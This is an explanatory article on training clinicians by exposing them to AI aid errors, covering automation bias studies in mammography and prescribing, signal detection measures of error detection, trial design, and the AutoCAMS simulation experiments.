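# Training clinicians by exposing them to AI failure cases

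## What is failure-exposure training, and what problem is it meant to solve?

In failure-exposure training, users of an automated aid encounter its real or staged errors and learn that they were errors. In medicine, the aid is usually an AI system that reads an image, suggests a diagnosis or warns about a prescription. The hope is that clinicians who have seen its mistakes in a classroom or simulation will catch later ones in patient care. Psychologists first tested the idea with people running a simulated industrial process, and medical educators have since adopted it.

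Screening mammography illustrates the problem. A radiologist reads X-ray images alongside software that outlines suspicious areas and scores each one. If the software outlines nothing on the images of a woman with a small cancer in dense tissue, the radiologist may move on to the next patient. Reading alone, the radiologist might have looked longer at that tissue and called her back for more tests. Hall, in *New Study Examines Key Factors with False Negatives on AI Mammography Analysis*, reports that one commercial program, Lunit Insight MMG, failed to flag 154 of 1,097 invasive cancers (14%). The researchers classed 61.7% of those misses as actionable, meaning roughly that the images showed enough for a reader to act on. They linked such misses to factors including dense breasts and tumours under two centimetres.

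### Bias, complacency and two kinds of error

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking the evidence oneself. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which general practitioners showed this bias. The doctors chose drugs for clinical scenarios, received wrong advice from a computer, and sometimes changed a correct choice to an incorrect one.

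Complacency means checking an automated aid less than its error rate warrants. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch an aid's errors when it has been generally reliable, when they are handling several tasks and when their shift is nearly over. A radiologist who searches every unflagged mammogram thoroughly at 9 a.m. but only glances at them at 5 p.m. has become complacent, even if none of the later images contains a cancer.

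The resulting errors take two forms. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from the aid. For example, *Black Box Warning* cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Clinicians accepted incorrect computer diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, a rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when no alert appears and a doctor prescribes a drug that is dangerous for the patient.

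Lyell and colleagues produced both errors in one experiment with 120 students in the last two years of Australian medical degrees. Each student used a simulated prescribing system to prescribe for nine invented patients, and each patient's list included one drug they should not have had. In some scenarios, the software gave no alert for the dangerous drug and a false alert for a safe one. The students then missed the dangerous drug 77.8% of the time, compared with 49.1% without software support. They withheld the safe drug 64.3% of the time, compared with 7.4% without support. When the alerts were correct, they missed the dangerous drug in only 8.3% of scenarios. Throughout the experiment, students had easy access to a standard drug reference that would have exposed either error.

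### How far wrong output misleads radiologists

Specialists do somewhat better than those students. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard set of categories for grading breast images, which guides the next step in care. The researchers chose a category to suggest for each image beforehand and presented it as the output of an AI system. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for twelve of the next forty.

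| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced group still got more than half of these cases wrong. They had been in practice for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a news report from the Radiological Society of North America. Inexperienced readers were also the most easily swayed towards a more alarming category than the image deserved. The drop from 80% to 20% is larger than the harm, because the radiologists saw a suggestion for every image, and the drop therefore includes whatever the correct suggestions added as well as what the wrong ones took away.

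*Automation bias in action*, an eye-tracking study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), does have an unaided baseline. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI while a camera tracked their gaze. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with a commercial system from Lunit, which marked any region it scored 10 or more out of 100. The researchers chose the cases so that the software would often be wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14. On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. These are omission errors, whereas Dratsch and colleagues mostly measured commission errors.

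On the false alarms, specificity, the share of cancer-free cases that readers correctly cleared, unexpectedly rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, AuntMinnie's news report on the full paper in *Radiology* (July 2026), describes one such case, a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious region when they read alone. Only two did so with the AI, which had put three marks on it with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Perhaps the low scores reassured them. The readers may also have become less ready to recall anyone in the second round, which alone would both lower sensitivity and raise specificity. The gaze data count somewhat against this second explanation, because the readers' visual search changed only on cases where the AI was wrong, as the researchers told Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation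 and AI Automation Bias*.

Even on the missed cancers, the fixation rate changed little, from 0.47 per second without the AI to 0.44 with it. Taib and colleagues interpret this as reduced search effort, which is plausible, but 6% seems a small drop to account for the loss of nearly half the readers' sensitivity. Some of those readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it. Similarly, Lyell and colleagues mention earlier work in which some people followed wrong advice even after consulting all the information that contradicted it. If some readers did dismiss cancers they had looked at, a course that only persuades clinicians to look longer will leave part of the problem unsolved.

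Neither mammography study shows how large the effect would be in an ordinary clinic, because the staged errors in both were far more frequent than real ones. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinicians' reasoning, points out that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is well above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for any patient. In the eye-tracking test, the software was wrong on 28 of 60 cases. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, ran a different commercial product on examinations from 17 years of Norwegian screening. With the threshold set so that the software labelled 70% of examinations negative, it missed 732 of the 7,789 cancers. That is about 0.7 missed cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared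 with 14 in 60 in the eye-tracking test.

The low rate is reassuring for patients, but it gives clinicians few chances to learn from the AI's failures. A radiologist who read 5,000 such examinations a year would encounter three or four of these misses, and would usually not find out at the time. Of the 732 cancers, 625 were interval cancers, most of which were discovered in the two years after a negative screening result. A clinician can therefore work with an AI for a long time, occasionally be misled by it, and notice only its successes. Staging failures in training is one way to give clinicians the experience they lack.

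Training is one of several remedies, and the others all leave some errors for clinicians to catch. Dratsch suggested to RSNA that software might display a confidence level for each output, and that users who feel accountable for their decisions are less prone to the bias. Taib and colleagues would have vendors set their thresholds to miss fewer cancers, although more marks on the screen slow reading, from a median of 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna whose editorial Hall quotes, thinks regular testing of the AI at each hospital is probably the most reliable solution.

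### Warning, demonstration and practice

People use "training" to mean at least three different things here, and much of the disagreement over whether training works comes from treating them as the same thing.

The simplest is to warn clinicians that the AI can be wrong. Lyell and colleagues told their students that the alerts were highly accurate but had occasionally been incorrect, and that they should always double-check with the drug reference. Every student got this warning, so the experiment doesn't measure how much it helped, but their error rates, given above, were still high. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes similar work on chest X-rays, in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. A much-cited review from before the current generation of AI, *Complacency and bias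 in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. That may be too strong, because *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, a paper on visual search, cites several experiments in which what people heard about computer-aided detection changed how much they over-relied on it.

One reason a warning might fail is that people can't feel the bias affecting them. *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, an opinion piece by Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, contrasts it with tiredness, which radiologists can feel coming on. A student can believe that alerts are sometimes wrong and still not suspect the one in front of them.

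A demonstration goes further than a general warning by showing the class what the errors look like. A teacher might put up a series of mammograms on which the software missed a cancer and point to where each cancer was. In another RSNA report, the radiologist Lisa Mullen says it is critical that radiologists understand what the software could miss. But the class knows before looking that the software got these cases wrong, so nobody has to choose between the software's answer and their own.

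When trainees practice with wrong advice, they read a case alongside the AI's output, commit to a decision, and only then learn the correct answer, which sometimes contradicts the AI. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends similar exercises for clinicians who treat sepsis, using simulated patients and deliberately wrong AI recommendations. Demonstration and practice both count as failure-exposure training, but a warning alone does not, because the user never sees an error.

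The most obvious reason to expect more from practice than from the other two is that it surprises the trainee. A trainee who clears a mammogram because the AI called it normal, and then sees the cancer, has made the mistake personally and will probably remember it better than a mistake on a teacher's slide.

Practice also corrects the trainee's estimate of how reliable the aid is. People usually first see a new system when it is working well. Sánchez notes that the ten correct suggestions at the start of the Dratsch experiment served to establish the system's credibility, and the instructional video that Lyell and colleagues gave their students demonstrated alerts that worked. A single failure shows that an aid is imperfect, but ten successes hardly distinguish an imperfect aid from a perfect one. An aid that is right 95% of the time, with independent errors, has about a 60% chance (0.95^10)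 of giving ten correct answers in a row.

Checking is also partly a matter of habit. The medical students knew that the drug reference existed and that they should use it, but they may not have been in the habit of opening it before they accepted an alert, or when no alert had come. Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own reading before they open the AI's output, and a trainee could rehearse that order until it took no effort. Practice with feedback might even help those who look at the evidence and still go along with the AI, because they would find out that they had done so, though this is conjecture.

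The rival expectation is that the training only makes clinicians distrust the AI, so that they reject more of its output across the board without getting better at spotting its mistakes. This fear is reasonable, because people who see an algorithm err sometimes avoid it afterwards even when it outperforms the alternative. The design of the training adds to the risk. A session has to include many failures to be worth the time, and trainees who take the session's error rate for the real one will greatly overestimate how often the software fails.

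Clinicians who distrust AI can miss disease. In MASAI, a Swedish screening trial with more than 105,000 women that Sánchez reviews, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists, with no loss of specificity. A smaller study, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, found that scepticism towards AI both helped and harmed accuracy. When the first opinion on a mammogram was wrong, the second reader had about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision if that opinion came from an AI rather than a colleague. But second readers also dismissed a small number of cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. If training led radiologists to ignore every AI mark, they would make no commission errors, and a trial that counted only rejected wrong suggestions would give them a perfect score.

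## How can better error detection be told apart from lower trust in general?

Counting accepted errors doesn't distinguish skill from distrust, since a clinician who ignores the AI entirely scores as well as one who recognises every error. The overall rate of reliance on the AI doesn't help much either. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. They get every case right if they override only incorrect recommendations, but just a third right if they override only correct ones. A trial therefore has to record how users respond to both correct and incorrect output.

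### Treating the AI's errors as the signal

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates skill at spotting errors from general wariness. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. The signal is an error by the AI, so rejecting a wrong output is a hit and rejecting a right one is a false alarm. A radiologist can reject an output by dismissing a mark, which avoids a commission error, or by acting on something the software left unmarked, which avoids an omission error.

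The theory assumes that each output makes the user suspicious to some degree, and that the user rejects an output when suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but some wrong answers look fine and some right ones look odd. Discrimination (d′) is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong outputs and the average for right ones, in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means that the user is reluctant to reject, and a negative c means that the user rejects readily.

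Let H be the share of wrong outputs that the user rejects, and F the share of right outputs that the user rejects. The standard formulas, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies to language models deciding when to act, are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Someone who rejects wrong and right outputs at the same rate has a d′ of zero, whatever that rate is.

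Suppose an AI is wrong in 10 of 100 cases. Before training, a reader rejects 4 of the 10 wrong outputs and 4 of the 90 right ones. H is then 0.40 and F is 0.044. Their z values are −0.25 and −1.70, so d′ is 1.45. The table compares this reader's results after two imaginary courses.

| | Wrong outputs rejected (of 10) | Right outputs rejected (of 90) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 | 4 | 1.45 | 0.98 |
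| After course A | 7 | 4 | 2.23 | 0.59 |
| After course B | 7 | 16 | 1.45 | 0.20 |

Both courses halve the number of accepted errors, from six to three, but only A teaches the reader to detect them. After B, the reader is more likely to reject any output, right or wrong, and no better at telling the two apart.

The criterion, c, also fell after course A, although the reader rejected no more correct outputs than before. It fell because c is measured from the midpoint, which moves when wrong outputs start to look more suspicious. A lower c alone therefore does not show that a course lowered trust in general, and it is safer to look at d′ together with F.

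Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these measures. The reader handles 90 of the 100 outputs correctly before training, 93 after A and 81 after B, but someone who accepted every output without checking it would also score 90.

d′ has some practical problems. The formulas assume that suspicion varies as much for wrong outputs as for right ones, which may not be true. They also break down when a reader rejects all or none of the outputs of one type, because z is then infinite. This will happen fairly often with only ten wrong outputs, so researchers usually adjust the count by half a case, changing 10 out of 10 to 9.5.

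A bigger problem is that d′ can rise for reasons unrelated to the AI. A course that taught radiologists to read mammograms better would help them notice when the software was wrong, even if it never mentioned the software. To credit the improvement to failure-exposure training, researchers need to know how well the same people read without AI.

### When more suspicion is worth having

Per 100 cases, Course B catches three more errors and adds 12 needless rejections, so it is still worth having if a missed error does more than four times as much harm as a needless rejection. More generally, signal detection theory shows that the best criterion depends on the payoffs. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses this theory to model people working with automated aids.

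It also depends on how often the AI is wrong. The number of needless rejections for each extra error caught is:

(rise in F ÷ rise in H) × (share of outputs that are right ÷ share that are wrong)

For course B, this is (0.133 ÷ 0.30) × 9, or 4. If the AI were wrong in 1 case per 100 and the reader's habits stayed the same, the figure would be 44. In the Norwegian screening data, the software missed a cancer in roughly 1 of every 1,000 examinations it labelled negative, which would make the figure about 440.

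Whether 440 is too many depends on what rejecting the output involves. If it means looking at the image for another half-minute, the extra looks take under four hours in total, and many people would think that worthwhile to find a cancer. Recalling 440 healthy women for more tests is much harder to justify. A trial with many staged errors could therefore make B look worthwhile when it would not be in the clinic.

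Course A is better than B however a hospital weighs missed errors against needless rejections, because it catches as many errors with fewer needless rejections. A hospital that wanted only B's effect could try telling its readers to be more suspicious, which is cheaper than collecting failure cases.

### Measures that start from the user's own answer

Many studies of AI advice report a different pair of measures, from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Users answer each case alone, see the AI's answer, and then answer again. The first answer matters because a user who ends up agreeing with the AI may have held that view all along. Schemmer and colleagues therefore count only cases in which the user and the AI initially disagreed and one of them was right:

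relative AI reliance = cases where the user switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where the user was first wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = cases where the user kept a right answer ÷ all cases where the user was first right and the AI wrong

Ideally both would be 100%. Low relative AI reliance is under-reliance, and low relative self-reliance is over-reliance.

Relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance have to be read together, as results from Schemmer and colleagues illustrate. In their study, about 200 crowdworkers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. In the group that got AI advice without explanations, relative self-reliance was 72%, which Schemmer and colleagues took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But relative AI reliance was only 30%, so the same people also stuck to their own answer 70% of the time when the AI was right, which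 means they hardly distinguished right advice from wrong (d′ is about 0.04).

A similar pattern could make a bad course look good. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 laypeople diagnosed invented patients with help from two AI tools. Each tool gave 30 right and 30 wrong answers, but one suggested dengue fever far too often. Relative self-reliance was higher with that tool (0.75, compared with 0.58 for the other), which on its own would look like better resistance to errors. But most users had largely stopped taking that tool's advice, and relative AI reliance was 0.12, compared with 0.55 for the other tool.

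People often lean towards rejecting AI advice even when nobody has made them suspicious of it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets covering 1,229 people, about 150 of them clinicians. When participants disagreed with the AI, they kept a right answer against wrong advice 80% of the time, but took right advice only 34% of the time. Berger and colleagues also calculate d′ and c, but they count accepting right advice as the hit, rather than rejecting wrong advice. This leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of c, which is easy to overlook when comparing studies.

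Evidence from clinicians is scarce. Of 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 tested novices. An exception is *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026), in which 46 physicians who work in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered each question alone, then saw a language model's answer with the passages it cited and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

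In 171 of the 736 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and the model was right. The physician switched in 110 of these, so relative AI reliance was 64.3%. In another 48, the physician was right and the model wrong, and the physician held firm in 31, so relative self-reliance was 64.6%. In other words, these physicians rejected wrong advice about 65% of the time and right advice about 36% of the time. That gives a d′ of about 0.74 and a criterion close to zero, meaning that they discriminated moderately well and had no general lean towards or away from the model. (This d′ shouldn't be compared with the 1.45 in the worked example, which included cases where the reader and the AI agreed.)

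The estimate of self-reliance is imprecise because it rests on 48 cases, about one per physician, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 51% to 78%. Also, when a physician and the model disagree and one of them is right, spotting the model's error amounts to knowing that one's own answer is correct. Physicians who switched to the model's answer whenever they felt unsure could therefore score well on both measures without knowing anything about the model's weaknesses.

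Chanda and colleagues also asked the physicians whether the cited passages supported the model's answer. When they thought at least one did, relative AI reliance was 76.9% and relative self-reliance was 34.8%. When they thought none did, the figures were 34.0% and 92.0%. Most of this difference comes from the criterion, which works out at about 0.56 with perceived support and −0.91 without it. Discrimination was also worse with perceived support, though each self-reliance figure rests on 25 cases or fewer. Judged by self-reliance alone, it would be best for every citation to seem unconvincing, but the physicians would then lose most of the model's right answers.

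*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues against judging reliance by whether the AI turned out to be right. A reader who sensibly follows a reliable AI on an uncertain case will sometimes accept a wrong answer, which the usual measures count as over-reliance. Guo and colleagues start from the score of an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available information to choose between the human's answer and the AI's. They then calculate the best score this decision-maker could get while following the AI exactly as often as the real users did. The difference between these two scores is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little. The difference between the second score and the users' actual score is the loss from following the AI on the wrong cases.

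These losses correspond roughly to the criterion and d′, but are in units that people care about, such as money or missed diagnoses. However, estimating what an ideal decision-maker would do takes a lot of data, and a small trial of clinicians may not have enough.

### Deciding when the AI was wrong

All these measures need a reference standard, a set of answers treated as correct. If the standard is wrong, the measures are wrong too. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (November 2026) show how much this can matter in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*. They asked 51 high-school students, none with medical training, to label 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis with and without an imperfect AI. They then scored the students' decisions twice, once against the labels from the public repository that supplied the images and once against the grades of a new panel of one radiologist and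 two radiology residents.

The panel placed 23 of the 50 images in a borderline grade that counts as neither healthy nor diseased, and moved five others from healthy to diseased. Under the repository's labels, students accepted a wrong AI output in 15.6% of AI-assisted decisions. Under the panel's grades, with the borderline images left out, the rate was 7.8%. A little over half of the drop came from leaving out those images, and the rest from relabelling the five. The apparent benefit of AI assistance also shrank, from 4.9 percentage points to a statistically non-significant 2.4.

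The d′ calculated from the published shares is about 0.55 under the repository's labels and 1.44 under the panel's grades. That difference is larger than the gain from course A in the worked example, and it comes entirely from how the researchers scored the same student decisions.

It isn't clear that the panel's grades were more accurate than the repository's. Panel members agreed on exact grades only slightly more than chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement), and their grades were higher on average than the repository's. Baltay and colleagues therefore conclude only that the results depend on the standard.

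Failure-exposure training is especially vulnerable to this problem because its organisers are likely to use the same labels to choose the teaching cases. If a label is wrong, the course presents a correct output as an error and teaches clinicians to reject others like it. A test marked with the same labels would reward them for doing so. Biopsies and follow-up can settle whether cancer was present in many cases. Where only expert opinion is available, a panel that hasn't seen the AI's output should grade the images before the trial, and the researchers should report borderline cases separately.

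### The smallest trial that could answer the question

A trial needs three randomly assigned groups of clinicians to separate better error detection from general distrust. The exposure group practises with the AI's output, some of it wrong, and gets feedback on each case. The information-only group reads the same cases without the AI and also learns the answers, so it gets equal practice at reading images. This group is told how often the AI errs and what kinds of error it makes, but never sees an example. A third group, with no training, is needed because taking the tests may itself change how people read images.

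The important comparison is between the group shown failure cases and the group given only information. If the two do equally well, and better than the untrained group, a leaflet might work as well as a session of failure cases.

Each clinician then reads perhaps 100 new cases with the AI. The AI is right in 90 of them. In five it makes a kind of error that the exposure group saw in training, such as missing a small cancer in dense tissue. In the other five it makes a new kind of error, such as marking a surgical scar as suspicious. The cases with right advice are needed to measure F, without which d′ can't be calculated. They also help keep researchers from mistaking general suspicion for a skill that carried over to new errors, because a group that had only become more suspicious would reject more errors of every kind, including new ones.

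The main analysis should test whether training changed the rejection of wrong output more than the rejection of right output. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) provides a good model for this test, although it concerns explanations, not training. Adding explanations to AI advice increased appropriate reliance overall, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice (p = 0.387), so the gain is not evidence that explanations helped people tell them apart. The analysis should compare the two changes directly, because a significant change on wrong output and a non-significant one on right output may not differ significantly from each other.

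The clinicians also need to read the test cases without AI. Asking for an unaided answer just before showing the AI's output is convenient, and the reliance measures assume this order. However, forming one's own view first is a suggested remedy for automation bias, so this order could improve everyone's performance and hide the effect of training. Holding the unaided session some weeks apart from the AI-aided one avoids this problem but adds some noise, since people don't always read the same image the same way twice.

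With 30 clinicians per group, each group would make 150 decisions on familiar errors. That is enough to detect a difference of about 16 percentage points between two groups in the share of errors caught, with the usual 80% power, so Course A's 30-point gain would be easy to detect. This calculation treats every decision as independent. Decisions by the same clinician or about the same image tend to be similar, so the real trial would have to be somewhat larger. Even 90 clinicians is nearly twice as many as Chanda and colleagues tested. Lowering the AI's error rate from 10% to a more realistic level would require still more cases or clinicians.

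Researchers may also want to measure outcomes such as the combined accuracy of clinician and AI, or whether clinicians can predict which cases the AI will get wrong. Neither can replace comparing how clinicians respond to wrong and right AI output.

Finally, all three groups should take a second test some months later, on fresh cases and without a reminder of the training, because its effects on discrimination and on the criterion could fade at different speeds. A radiologist who accepted a wrong output last week may be suspicious of everything the software produces. After a few months of mostly correct output, that suspicion could disappear while some ability to recognise the software's errors remains. Or the radiologist could forget what the errors looked like and remember only that the software makes them.

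## Did operators who met automation failures in training catch later ones?

Psychologists in Berlin have run a simpler, two-group version of this trial with students operating a simulated spacecraft. One group saw an automated aid make errors during training, and the other was only warned that errors could happen. Most participants in the older aviation research on the same question were also students, and none of this evidence comes from clinicians.

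### The AutoCAMS simulation

The Berlin experiments use AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Five subsystems regulate oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity, and they normally run by themselves. The participant, or operator, supervises them and steps in when something breaks. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a version with nine possible faults, such as a blocked valve, a leaking valve or a defective sensor.

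When a fault occurs, a red alarm light comes on and a clock starts. An automated aid displays a diagnosis, for example that a certain valve is stuck open. The operator can send the matching repair order at once or first check the diagnosis against the tank levels, flow rates and history graphs. These readings are hidden, and clicking on one displays it for ten seconds. Each fault has its own symptoms, so two to four readings are enough to confirm or refute most diagnoses. For the hardest faults, the operator must also adjust the system and watch how it responds.

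The repair takes a minute, during which the operator controls the damaged subsystem by hand. The light then turns green if the diagnosis was right; otherwise it stays red, and the manual work continues until the operator orders the correct repair.

Operators also record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears at random about twice a minute. These two smaller jobs divide their attention, which makes complacency more likely.

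The aid can fail in two ways. In a false diagnosis, it flags a fault but misidentifies it, and an operator who orders the repair it suggests makes a commission error. In an automation miss, it doesn't flag the fault, which can lead the operator to overlook it too, an omission error. The experiments described here mostly concern false diagnoses.

### Turning clicks into a measure of complacency

In most jobs it is hard to know whether someone checked an aid's answer, because looking leaves no trace. In AutoCAMS every look takes a click, and the computer logs it. The researchers work out in advance which readings a careful operator would open for each diagnosis. They then calculate, for each fault:

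verification score = listed readings opened before the first repair order ÷ all readings on the list

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey explain in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* that the score runs from 0, for an operator who checks nothing, to 1, for one who checks everything. An operator who opens three readings from a list of four scores 0.75. A reading opened after the repair order doesn't count.

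A low score does not always mean complacency, because the score depends on which readings are counted. Manzey and colleagues calculated it twice, once for all readings that could help and once for only the strictly necessary ones. Over three 40-minute blocks of work with an aid, operators opened fewer and fewer of the helpful readings but continued to open about 93.5% of the necessary ones. They seem to have learned which readings they could do without. Bahner and colleagues counted all the helpful readings, and their participants opened about 60% on average. Some of the 40% they left unopened may also have been readings they had learned they didn't need.

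The score also can't show whether the operator took in what was on the screen, which turned out to be important.

### False diagnoses in training, compared with a warning

In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey published the first evidence that exposure to failures changes how people check an aid. In their experiment, 24 participants learned to use a diagnostic aid and were warned that it could fail. During training, the aid gave false diagnoses to one group but not the other. Both groups then used the aid in a test phase, in which it eventually gave a false diagnosis.

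Bahner and colleagues report that participants who had experienced the aid's false diagnoses checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been warned that it could fail. The difference was statistically significant, although the training did not eliminate complacency. Both groups knew that the aid could fail, so that knowledge cannot explain the difference.

More checking is a more encouraging result than more rejections would have been, because an operator who checks the readings and finds that they fit will still accept the diagnosis. Checking takes time, but it need not lead operators to reject correct diagnoses. The participants also didn't seem to have become suspicious of everything about the aid, since they did not look at the system more often while it was reporting no fault. But checking more often doesn't by itself make operators better at telling correct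 diagnoses from wrong ones, since they must also notice when the readings don't fit.

The evidence on commission errors is much weaker. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants in this experiment, or five people, followed the false diagnosis. These five had generally checked less than the others, so one would expect more checking to mean fewer errors. But five errors are too few to test whether the training prevented any. If there were 12 people in each group, only a split of five to zero would have been statistically significant (p = 0.04 by Fisher's exact test). Even a split of four to one would give p = 0.32.

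A trial with one false diagnosis per person needs to be far larger. If 40% of warned operators follow the false diagnosis, researchers would need about 80 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 20%. They can't easily make up the numbers by testing each person several times, because an operator who accepts a false diagnosis sees a minute later that the light is still red, which gives the comparison group failure exposure too. Bahner and colleagues observed something like this with automation misses. The group that had only been warned did much better at the second miss than at the first.

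The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues provides somewhat better evidence on errors. Of 44 operators who had already met a false diagnosis that day, 2 followed a later false diagnosis, compared with 9 of 44 who had not met one.

### Looking but not seeing

Their first experiment shows why operators can check for errors and still miss them. It divided 56 engineering students into four groups of 14. One group diagnosed every fault without an aid, and each of the other three had a different aid. The simplest aid displayed a diagnosis, the next also listed the steps to take, and the most automated one carried out those steps once the operator agreed.

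The students learned the system in a four-and-a-half-hour session, and all passed a test on it. On the second day, those with an aid practised using it while it gave only correct diagnoses. The researchers told them that it was reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. None of them saw the aid fail during training, so the experiment shows how people behave after a warning alone.

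After 18 correct diagnoses in a row, the aid gave a false one, and 18 of the 42 operators with an aid (43%) followed it. The rate was 43% with the simplest aid, 50% with the next and 36% with the most automated. These differences were not significant, and the groups were so small that one person changed a group's rate by seven percentage points. Of the 14 operators without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

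The operators with an aid had not forgotten how to diagnose faults. When the researchers took it away for the last block, their accuracy was not significantly different from that in the first block, before they had used it. The aid was also worth having. Even counting the false diagnosis, operators with an aid got about 98% of faults right over the three blocks in which they used it, compared with about 91% for the group without one. An operator who distrusted the aid enough to ignore it would probably have done worse overall.

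Of the 18 operators who made errors, seven hadn't checked the diagnosis. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, but still ordered the wrong repair.

Operators who caught the false diagnosis spent much longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because they had noticed that something didn't fit. Those who followed it spent the same time as usual. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing", meaning that the operators still routinely opened the readings but no longer paid attention to what they showed. Before the false diagnosis, the two sets of operators had spent about the same time per reading, so a supervisor could not have used this measure to predict who would go wrong.

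Timing alone doesn't establish this explanation, because an operator who noticed the contradiction and immediately dismissed it would also have spent no extra time. Manzey and colleagues doubted this had happened, since the students were well trained and the readings unequivocally contradicted the diagnosis, but they accepted that the data were inconclusive.

They therefore added a recall test to the second experiment, which *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey) also reports. The simulation stopped as soon as the operator had accepted or rejected the false diagnosis, and the researchers asked what the readings had shown. Five operators had opened all the necessary readings and still followed the aid, and four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it was much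 lower. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because only 4 of the 77 operators who caught the error had similar trouble. However, the direct evidence that operators can look at readings without taking them in is limited to these four people.

A course that only gets people to check more has a limited effect, because some people check fully and still follow a wrong aid. In the first experiment, 18 of the 42 operators with an aid (43%) erred, and 11 of those 18 had opened every necessary reading. At most, all 24 operators who caught the error had done so too, which would make 35 who checked fully. So at least 31% of those who checked fully still followed the aid. If a course had persuaded everyone to check fully, and the operators it persuaded had done no better than those who already did, the error rate would have fallen from 43% to 31% at best.

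How much this matters probably varies with the task. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, only about 20% of the participants who followed a false diagnosis had opened everything they needed, compared with 61% here. Persuading participants to check more could therefore have helped more in Bahner's experiment.

The same may be true of the breast-screening readers in the eye-tracking study. A trainer who saw their eyes moving over the image as usual might conclude that they were checking it properly.

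Experiencing failures in training might also make people pay more attention to the readings they open, which would explain why so few operators in the second experiment followed a false diagnosis after encountering an earlier one. A course could encourage this attention by having trainees say what they expect a reading to show before they open it, since a wrong prediction is hard to overlook. The Berlin experiments did not test this exercise.

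### How far a spacecraft resembles a clinic

In AutoCAMS, a trained operator who checks the right readings will know whether the aid is wrong, because a flow rate is either low or normal. But a shadow in dense breast tissue may remain ambiguous however long the radiologist looks at it. More checking is therefore likely to help clinicians most where they can quickly look up firm evidence, as the medical students could with a drug reference, and less where the evidence is itself a matter of judgement.

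An operator who orders the wrong repair finds out in a minute, whereas radiologists seldom learn promptly that they missed a cancer. The benefit of training could therefore fade sooner in medicine if nothing in daily practice renews it.

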